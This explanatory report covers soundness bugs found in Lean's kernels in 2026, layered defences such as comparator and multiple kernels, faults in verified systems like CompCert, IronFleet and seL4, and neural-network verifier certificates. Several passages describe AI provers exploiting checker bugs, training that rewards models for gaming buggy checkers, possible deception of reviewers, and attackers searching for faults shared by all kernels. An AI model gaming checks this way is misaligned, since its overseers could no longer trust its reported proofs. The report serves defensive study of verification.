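The manual describes four levels of checking. At the lowest, the user looks for a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. This is enough for everyday work, but an imported theorem may still have a gap in its proof.

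The marks can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem in Lean 4.33.1. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. The security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

The next level is to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, and any other axiom in the list is a warning. A gap in the proof appears in the list as an extra axiom, even if the gap is in an imported file.

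The next check is lean4checker, which reads the proofs Lean has stored on disk and runs them through the kernel again. It catches programs that add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

An example from January 2026 in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of Lean users' discussions, got past both of these levels. A short program made a malformed number and sent it to the kernel. Lean then "proved" both that this number was not at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater. These statements contradict each other, so anything follows from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The only axiom listed was a standard one, and lean4checker accepted the result. The person who posted the example thought it could in principle have claimed bounties on a website that paid for proofs.

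Lean is hard to defend at these levels because a Lean file can change Lean itself. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that a file can redefine the command that declares a theorem, so that the text no longer means what it appears to mean. The file can also run any program while Lean is building it, including one that tampers with the copy of Lean on the reader's disk. After such tampering, later checks on the same machine provide little assurance.

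The highest level is a tool called comparator. It works roughly as follows.

1. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and a gap where the proof should go.
2. The untrusted author, who may be an AI system, submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where its code cannot reach the rest of the computer.
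4. It exports the proof from the sandbox as plain data, which cannot run any code.
5. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It runs the proof through one or more kernels.

This defeats tricks with notation and with Lean's stored files, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the kernels themselves. Kumar's exploit worked even through comparator if the user relied on the official kernel alone. In July a second kernel was optional, and the page for Lean's *Comparator* explains how users could install nanoda as one.

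By December, Lean came with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, Lean4Lean, and two that the manual describes as verified, con-leche and con-ron. Comparator's "paranoid" option runs several independently written kernels, and the manual recommends always setting it when a proof may be malicious. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator's own code, and someone has to read the statement in the challenge file.

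### The other soundness bugs of 2026

Kumar's exploit was one of several that people found with the help of AI models that summer. The table lists those credited to a named finder in Lean's release notes.

| Fix released | Fault | Found by | Would other checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel let a certain kind of definition contain leftover variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator |
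| 28 July | The kernel did not check phantom parameters in nested inductive types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel reused earlier answers about which expressions are equal | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel could mistake a proposition for ordinary data | Selsam, with the same models | Not nanoda, though Lean4Lean probably would have |
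| 14 September | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | Selsam, with the same models | Yes, any kernel that does not run on Lean's own runtime |

Hulin's bug was the least worrying of these. According to Lean (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

In August, after going through the kernel again, the developers published a longer list in the notes on version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026). It includes five soundness bugs, Hulin's and Kumar's among them, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false theorem pass comparator unless comparator also used an outside kernel such as nanoda. Several other changes on the list fixed no known bug but made the kernel check things it had not checked before.

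The bug about equal expressions came from a reasonable shortcut. Lean's equality test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes misses a real equality. It may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored equal expressions in groups, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also accept that A equals C.

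That yes was true, but the kernel's answer now depended on which checks it had already run. Selsam's input used this to make the kernel build a rule that did not fit its own stated type, then derived False from the mismatch. The new version stores each answer separately. According to Lean (2026), an OpenAI agent later produced two different exploits from this bug.

The overflowing counter was part of Lean's memory management, not its logic. A running Lean program counts how many places use each object in memory so that it can free the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about four billion values. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could force it to wrap, make the kernel use memory that the program had already freed, and use this to prove False.

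A proof that the kernel's source code follows Lean's rules might not have revealed this bug, because the bug was in the runtime that the kernel runs on. A second checker written in Lean uses the same runtime. Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, grants that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier, and the shared runtime is a good one.

The developers also found that old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers, contain bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. Lean now refuses to build with those versions. Two kernels written by different people in different languages could easily share a library like this one.

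### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can enter a kernel, is the best public evidence on how the alternatives compare. In late November 2026 its test suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and about 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. Lean ranks the entries first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject and how fast they are. That is the right order, because accepting an invalid proof can mislead everybody else, while rejecting a valid one takes up some of its author's time.

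Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, including the official kernel and nanoda. The other nine accepted between one and six each. Lean4Lean also accepted no invalid proofs, but it rejected seven valid tests, including the large file of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

Running several kernels takes surprisingly little processor time. The verified kernel con-ron checks Lean's main mathematical library in under ten minutes, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. Both verified kernels declined to process a few of the tests, which is an acceptable way for a kernel to fail.

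A perfect score is weaker evidence that a kernel is correct than it seems. The tests are public, so a kernel's author can keep fixing it until it passes them all, and the suite can only include invalid proofs that somebody has already thought of. Before 25 July, the official kernel could have passed every test in a suite like this.

### Does too much go into the kernel?

Paulson responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find a monstrous one tomorrow, but he objected to the design of Lean and Rocq, whose kernels contain the machinery for inductive types and recursive functions. Isabelle and HOL Light keep that machinery outside the kernel, in programs that have to build every such definition out of more basic notions. These programs are hard to write, but a mistake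 in them can't produce a false theorem.

Commenters on Hacker News gave the usual defence, which is that users of Lean and Rocq want to keep proofs as objects that other programs can check, and want the kernel to run the functions that appear in those proofs. HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation, so a user has to justify each step of a long computation separately. The same proof is much shorter if the kernel can calculate. One commenter called this a pragmatic choice but thought it was outdated now that writing formal proofs is fast.

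The bugs of 2026 mostly support Paulson's view. Kumar's exploit used the machinery that Paulson would move out of the kernel, and several items on the August list concern the same machinery. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the overflowing counter, and small kernels have had soundness bugs too, such as the badly renamed variables in Harrison's examples.

Breitner's project lean-inductive-models may offer a way to have both. It leaves the official kernel unchanged and translates its inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler checker can confirm. It rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. It is also a more independent check than a port of the same code, because it works differently in the part of Lean that has had the most trouble.

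### What a second checker is worth

Suppose a checker accepts an invalid proof with probability 0.001. If a second checker is equally good and fails independently, the chance that both accept the proof is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A third such checker would reduce that chance by another factor of a thousand.

Now suppose the two checkers share 10% of their faults, for example because they use the same library or because their developers misread the same rule. The chance that a shared fault lets the proof through is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining faults are independent and add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in ten thousand, so the second checker makes the result only ten times safer.

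| Number of checkers | No shared faults | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If two checkers share any faults, a third of the same kind adds almost nothing, because it would share them too. Reducing the shared part of the faults from 10% to 1% helps far more than adding checkers. This is a reason to choose a second checker that differs as much as possible from the first, even if it is slower.

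In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the experimenters ran every version on a million test cases. The individual programs were good, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Different people tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

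The Kernel Arena shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its entries made 29 wrong acceptances, an average of 0.3 for each of the 97 invalid proofs, yet six entries wrongly accepted the same proof. The six include two pairs of variants, so they represent four separate designs, which is still far more than one would expect from independent errors. The proof involves nested inductive types, the feature that Kumar exploited.

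### When somebody is looking for the joint fault

All these figures describe a proof that is wrong by accident, written by someone who doesn't know where the checkers' faults are. But Lean's kernels are public, so an attacker can test candidate proofs on all of them and submit only one that every kernel accepts.

If one candidate proof in a million gets past both checkers, an attacker who tries a million different ones has about a 63% chance that at least one works, and after ten million tries success is almost certain. These figures understate the risk because they assume that the attacker guesses blindly. A person or an AI model that reads the kernels' code learns from each failure. Such an attacker succeeds if there is a proof that exploits all the checkers at once and the attacker finds it before somebody fixes one of the bugs.

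Of the last four bugs in the table, all from last summer, two did not affect nanoda (the reused equalities and the overflowing counter). Nanoda accepted the exploit that passed off a proposition as ordinary data, and an outdated version of it accepted Kumar's exploit. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but two failures in four is far more than the one in a thousand expected if the checkers failed independently.

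A second checker is still well worth having, because all four exploits would have succeeded without one. With each additional checker of a really different design, the attacker must find another fault compatible with all the others, which is much harder than finding just any fault.

AI companies may produce such attackers without meaning to. Proof checkers are convenient for training because they can mark a model's answers automatically, but if a checker has a bug, training rewards the model for exploiting it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that such a model might also learn to deceive human reviewers. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company's models found the bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating on a task.

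Max and Thomas, who wrote it, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. He expects this because training so reliably produces models that cheat.

Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more models that exploit them. He is betting that people will notice quickly, because an exploit has to do something strange and there are many ways to inspect it. For instance, the Collatz proof contains a definition that Lean rejects if someone types it as ordinary source code. A program could run that test on every definition in a suspicious proof.

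This seems the more promising defence, though it works better for a short proof than for the millions of lines a model can now write. A reviewer could reasonably go further and refuse any proof that uses rare features without an obvious need. That would reject some proofs written in good faith, but their authors could rewrite them.

Time also helps the defender. Anybody can keep an exported proof file, so a false proof has to get past every future checker as well as the present ones. This is nearly enough in mathematics, where people can withdraw a theorem when a better kernel rejects its proof. It helps less when the proof is about a program that controls a valve, because the valve may already have opened. An operator who relies on such a proof should therefore keep the file, check it with each new version of the kernels, and be able to switch the program off as soon as one of them rejects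 it.

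## Errors found in formally verified systems

The attacks on Lean's kernels came from people and AI models looking for faults in a checker. Engineers who verify a compiler or an operating system are not trying to fool their checker. Their systems have also failed, but the cause has usually been in another part of the trusted base.

### Random tests of verified programs

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, and most of it has a machine-checked proof in Rocq. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) summarises the theorem: if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, then the assembly code (the processor's instructions in text form) behaves as the source code specifies.

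In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that this method found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

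Six of the CompCert bugs made it produce wrong code without warning, and all six were in its front end, which had no proof. One of them affected the C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert treated both sides as numbers that can't be negative, which turned -1 into 4,294,967,295, so it evaluated the comparison as false. Two other bugs produced instructions containing a number too large to fit, because CompCert's model of the processor left out the size limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected these instructions.

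All the other compilers had bugs in their optimisers, the middle part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. The researchers found none in CompCert's verified optimiser. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong code. They had designed Csmith to test optimisers, so this is strong evidence about the optimiser, but it is weaker evidence about the front end because Csmith never uses some of C's odder features.

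Csmith later found more bugs in CompCert. According to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, support for longer integers added many new cases, and the compiler stopped with an internal error on some that the developers had missed. Such failures are fairly harmless and don't contradict the theorem, which covers only compilations that succeed.

A similar test of lean-zip in April 2026 had a less clear-cut result. Ten AI agents had written this compression library and proved it correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems, given in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

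The tester deleted the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed mangled input to other software and detect crashes. They found two faults in 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours.

The first was in Lean's runtime, the software that every running Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. It did the addition with 64-bit numbers, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte zip archive that stated a false size could trigger this. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault.

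The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which no theorem covered. It used the size stated in the archive without checking it. If a tiny archive listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. An ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code itself. This is weak evidence that verification helped, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The fuzzers also mainly tested for crashes, so their results provide little evidence about whether the compression theorems hold.

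### Where verified code meets other code

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for a wider range of faults in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers share a job so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to keep their copies of the data consistent, and such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. In all three systems, the developers had verified the protocol code. A thin layer of ordinary code, the shim, connected it to the network and the disk.

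Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layers, two in specifications and three in the verification tools. None was in a protocol, although they had looked for protocol bugs in particular. They also found reports of 12 protocol bugs from a single year in four unverified systems, but they caution against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems do much more and have far more users.

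In a typical case, the proof of Chapar assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates to each other by a method that can deliver a message twice. If a user stores "NA" under some name and then replaces it with "Request", a second delivery of the first message makes the server restore "NA". In Verdi, a server regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between these two steps lost the data.

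One shim-layer bug appeared in code that Rocq had generated from verified source. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use, which grew as one server lagged further behind the others. When the lag exceeded 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made a server crash or hang, a serious failure for systems designed to stay available. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no shim bugs.

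Monniaux and Boulmé found much the same pattern when they reviewed the known bugs in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some instructions into longer sequences and prints everything as text. One extended version printed "and" for the instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result. Another bug could make a program copy a block of memory wrongly on four types of processor. Such bugs lasted because few programs use those instructions and nobody had tested every case systematically.

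They also looked at two parts of CompCert that worry specialists, the extra axioms it uses and the translation of Rocq code into OCaml. They found no bugs caused by either and suspect that researchers focus too much on these and too little on dull work such as testing the printer.

Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between verified and unverified code. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code, but a programmer's mistake survives verification only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

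### False assumptions about the machine

The operating-system kernel seL4 has an unusually clear list of what its proofs assume. Besides the compiler settings and the parts already mentioned, the list includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. The proofs also assume that no device, such as a network card, bypasses the kernel and writes to its memory. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every way they could leak. The developers know this is false, because the model ignores time, and an attacker can sometimes learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

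The last assumptions on the list are that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant Isabelle is correct. The developers think both are very unlikely to fail, and they tell anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two faults that affected verified versions of the kernel. The more serious one was in cache handling. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program could request cache maintenance for memory that no longer had a valid address. The kernel didn't check the address, so the processor raised an error while running the kernel and the whole system crashed. The program needed fairly broad rights to do this, but the fault was present in every earlier release. The other fault was that the kernel didn't keep one processor register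 separate when it switched between tasks, so one task could change a value that another was using.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because the proofs assumed that cache handling and task switching work correctly, and here they didn't. A developer on the seL4 mailing list (2024) explained an earlier cache fault in similar terms. seL4 let programs perform a certain operation on memory they could only read, but the processor did not, and the kernel halted.

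Faults in unverified versions of seL4 can be worse. The July release also fixed one on x86 processors that let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in another unverified x86 version. Its *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a fault that affected only an unverified multicore version, and the developer on the mailing list remarked that verification would otherwise have found it. Buyers who rely on seL4's verification therefore need to know which version a product contains.

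A false assumption can also be harmless for years. CompCert's model of the processor states which registers each instruction overwrites, and for three types of processor some of these lists were incomplete. This apparently caused no wrong code, because CompCert never kept anything important in the omitted registers. But if a developer had added an optimisation that did, and proved it correct, the compiler would have produced wrong code even though every proof was still valid.

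Joining two verified systems can also create a gap of this kind. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about the meaning of C.

### Tools around the checker

Fonseca and colleagues found three bugs in verification tools, all of them in IronFleet's. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran a verifier on each file and read the verifier's report. The report began with the number of errors. If the prover had crashed, a second message reported the crash, but NuBuild read only the first message. A crashed prover finds no errors, so when the prover crashed, NuBuild passed every program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood.

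The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with the wrong kind of library files. Because of the third bug, the verifier also reported that the files were verified if the user interrupted it on Linux or macOS.

Older versions of Lean had a similar bug. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), a command that searches for useful theorems could report success even when the kernel had not checked the proof. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

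In all these cases, the part that reasons about proofs either worked or would have worked had it been running. A simple precaution is to give the tools a false statement occasionally and check that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

None of the failures described here came from a soundness bug in a proof assistant's kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that such a bug has accidentally let an error into CompCert. Its developers would have had to trigger the bug unknowingly with innocent-looking code, and the resulting error would have had to be rare enough to escape testing. Lean's mathematical library supports this view. The official kernel still accepts the library now that the soundness bugs of 2026 are fixed, so the library's proofs evidently did not rely on those bugs by accident.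 This reasoning does not apply to proofs written by an AI system that gains from finding such a bug.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can be wrong even when every other layer works. IronFleet's server was supposed to carry out each request once, even if the network delivered it twice. The server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues turned off the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. A single request to add 1 to a counter could then have added 2.

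IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They had claimed that the server was "linearizable", which they understood not to require carrying out each request only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Even if they were right about the word, a customer could easily have expected the proof to guarantee more than it did.

The other specification bug was a simple mistake. In an example program for Chapar, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The check tested the message a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

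Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements on a much larger scale. They audited five benchmarks, collections of formally stated problems used to measure how well AI systems prove theorems in Lean. The benchmarks' 13 released versions contained 10,318 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate that a machine could check.

Many of the findings involve arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions are consistent, but they can change what a statement means. Suppose a car's specification requires that the distance to the next obstacle minus the braking distance is at least 0. If both distances are natural numbers, the requirement is always true. With 20 metres of road and a braking distance of 30 metres, Lean evaluates 20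 − 30 as 0, so there would be a correct proof that the car meets the specification even though it could not stop in time.

Contradictory assumptions make a statement just as empty. In an earlier version of one problem, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The problem required that no number smaller than N be a period. But a shift of 0 leaves every sequence unchanged, so no N could meet this requirement, and any conclusion followed from it.

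The figure of 4,833 exaggerates the problem because the same statement can appear in several versions of a benchmark, and the checks can't always determine whether a division is safe. On one benchmark, a language model reviewed the warnings and removed about a third of them without discarding any confirmed fault. Half of the 398 certified findings are uses of axioms or placeholders in a single benchmark.

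A faulty statement also often has no proof at all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified faults, and neither prover solved any. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The faults made the provers look worse than they were, but misled nobody about what had been proved. The audit is therefore good evidence that people often get formal statements wrong, but weaker evidence that they often produce correct proofs of the wrong statement.

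However, when other researchers repaired the statements that were too weak in one benchmark, the provers' scores fell, so some of the earlier successes had been proofs of easier statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention Problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed that a formal version of the problem was weaker than what Erdős had meant until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

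A surprisingly easy proof is thus a useful warning. Another good test is to break the program on purpose and see whether the verifier rejects it, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet.

### The errors by layer

The table sorts these errors by layer of the trusted base, with an extra row for unverified code in the same product. The compiler row includes a fault that the July release of seL4 had to deal with, in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated one function.

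| Layer | Errors found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet's missing requirement, Chapar's useless check, and faulty benchmark statements | 2, plus about 200 certified in benchmarks |
| Unverified code in the same product | CompCert's front end and printer, the shim layers, lean-zip's archive reader, unverified versions of seL4 | More than 20 |
| Model of the program and its surroundings | CompCert's missing size limit and incomplete register lists, seL4's cache handling and task switching | At least 8 |
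| Logic | No contradiction in a standard logic, but many added axioms or placeholders in one benchmark | 199 |
| Checker, kernel | None that led to a faulty verified system | 0 |
| Checker, surrounding tools | IronFleet's tools and Lean's search command | 4 |
| Compiler and runtime | Lean's memory error and GCC 14.2 | 2 |
| Operating system | None | 0 |
| Hardware | None | 0 |

The numbers can't be compared from row to row. The benchmark faults come from an automatic scan of ten thousand statements, while the two other specification faults come from months of reading code. The zeros for the operating system and the hardware mean very little, because Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded both, along with the core of the verifier, and the other searches hardly examined them. The numbers also cover only a handful of systems, some of them research prototypes.

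It is safer to compare the results of a single search. Fonseca and colleagues examined the shim layers and the protocols of the same three systems, and found 11 bugs in the shim layers and none in the protocols. If each bug had been equally likely to be in either part, the chance of this would have been 1 in 2,048. The shim layers were also much smaller than the verified code. Some of the difference may arise because code that deals with networks and disks is harder to get right, but the result would be hard to explain if verification did nothing.

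All these counts leave out faults that nobody has found. Specification faults are probably the most undercounted, because random testing is much better at finding crashes than at finding incorrect behavior that doesn't cause a crash. The counts also leave out bugs that verification caught before release, which makes verified systems look worse. For instance, seL4's developers found several of the issues fixed in July 2026 while working on new proofs.

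The number of known faults also grows when people look harder. *seL4 News*, published by the seL4 Foundation, announced a later release that followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover in verified versions of seL4. The developers thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed. seL4 had not become less safe, and a similar audit of the processors it runs on might well find faults to add to the hardware row.

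## Machine-checked safety claims about AI systems

The seL4 developers could write down what an operating-system kernel should do and then reason about its code line by line. Researchers can't do this with a neural network because it is a long calculation using thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. They can still prove some things about neural networks. Their tools have had bugs too, and those bugs help show whether the regress of verifiers is what limits safety proofs for AI.

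### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It tries either to find an input in the range that produces a forbidden output or to prove that there is none. One standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks used to choose how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs and 300 neurons, the units that combine several numbers into one.

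If the verifier finds a bad input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. A report that no bad input exists is harder to confirm, so Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified the verifier Marabou to produce certificates for such reports. They used Gyula Farkas's lemma that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious falsehood.

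Suppose a network computes y = 2x + 1 from a single input x, where x is at most 1, and any output y of at least 4 is forbidden. A bad input would have to satisfy all three constraints in this table.

| Constraint | Rewritten | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is at most 1 | 1 − x ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 − 2x ≥ 0 |
| y equals 2x + 1 | 2x + 1 − y = 0 | 1 | 2x + 1 − y = 0 |
| y is at least 4 | y − 4 ≥ 0 | 1 | y − 4 ≥ 0 |
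| Sum | | | −1 ≥ 0 |

Since −1 is not at least 0, there is no bad input. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that no multiplier is negative, since a negative multiplier would reverse its inequality.

Many neurons in real networks apply a nonlinear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the network first computes h = ReLU(x) and then y = 2h + 1. If x is positive, h equals x and the argument above still works. Otherwise h is 0, so y is 1, which is again less than 4. The certificate becomes a tree with a branch for each case and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case.

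Each neuron can double the number of branches, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially in this way. Verifiers avoid most of the branching by first working out limits on each neuron's output. A neuron whose input is always positive, for example, needs only one case.

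Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 questions about ACAS Xu, and for 113 of them it reported that there was no bad input. The certificates for these 113 had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total, or about 13,000 per question. The checker rejected 77 branch ends, spread over 16 questions, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou's arithmetic. A more exact solver then confirmed Marabou's conclusion for each of the 77 in under 20 seconds. Producing the certificates added only 5.7% to the running time on average. The certificates did not cover Marabou's first step, simplifying the question, so a bug there could have gone unnoticed.

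The checker was a C++ program that also used rounded arithmetic, so it needed checking too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with Imarabou, which calculates exactly. They wrote Imarabou in the language of the prover Imandra, which they used to prove that any multipliers that pass the check rule out a solution. They also proved that the two cases for each ReLU cover all possibilities, but left a correctness proof for the whole checker to future work.

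The more reliable checker was much slower. On 90 questions about a robot's navigation, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou took 106 seconds. Imarabou needed more than a hundred times as long to check the proofs as Marabou needed to find them, although checking is usually faster. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the delay to data structures they chose to make proofs about the checker easier, so a faster version seems possible. The regress was manageable here, with two steps from a complicated verifier to a simple checker with a proved core, but anyone who relies on the result then has to trust Imandra.

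### Hidden counterexamples

Most neural network verifiers produce no certificates, so people have to test the verifiers. This is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to many hard verification questions. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *SoundnessBench* by building networks with known faults. They trained small networks to resist small changes to their inputs almost everywhere, but to give the wrong answer on a few chosen inputs. In the two networks they examined closely, moving such an input by less than a thousandth was enough, on average, to restore the right answer. Ordinary searches missed these tiny regions. A verifier that reports a proof that such a network is safe must have a bug.

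The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers tested. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had the same bug because they used the same library. Some networks average the values in a small window that slides across an image. The library was written as if the window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong limits without warning when it didn't. Comparing the two verifiers' results would not have revealed the bug.

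The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported proofs ruling out 19 of the 20 counterexamples hidden in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used an outside optimisation program, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown. Marabou had also reported a proof for every transformer question in that year's International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. No other entrant could find a counterexample, and people discovered only later that the results were unsound.

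The competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) announces that every question in it has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. The announcement weakens the test because a developer could make a tool answer "unsafe" whenever it recognises the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary questions to prevent this.

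The results for 2026 appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 15 times in 16. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN, the winner, had one. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool with 955 wrong answers, had a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

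A clean record in the competition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A tool then loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, was one of the five tools with a clean record. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An AI-written verifier of this kind requires more trust than an AI-written proof, because no kernel can check its verdict. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for every claimed proof as a longer-term goal of the competition.

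### Which networks and which properties

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about it covered changes to its input, from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 weights, because their proposers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. Verifiers had to determine whether such a network gives the same answer when the brightness of each pixel changes by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual scale. The networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

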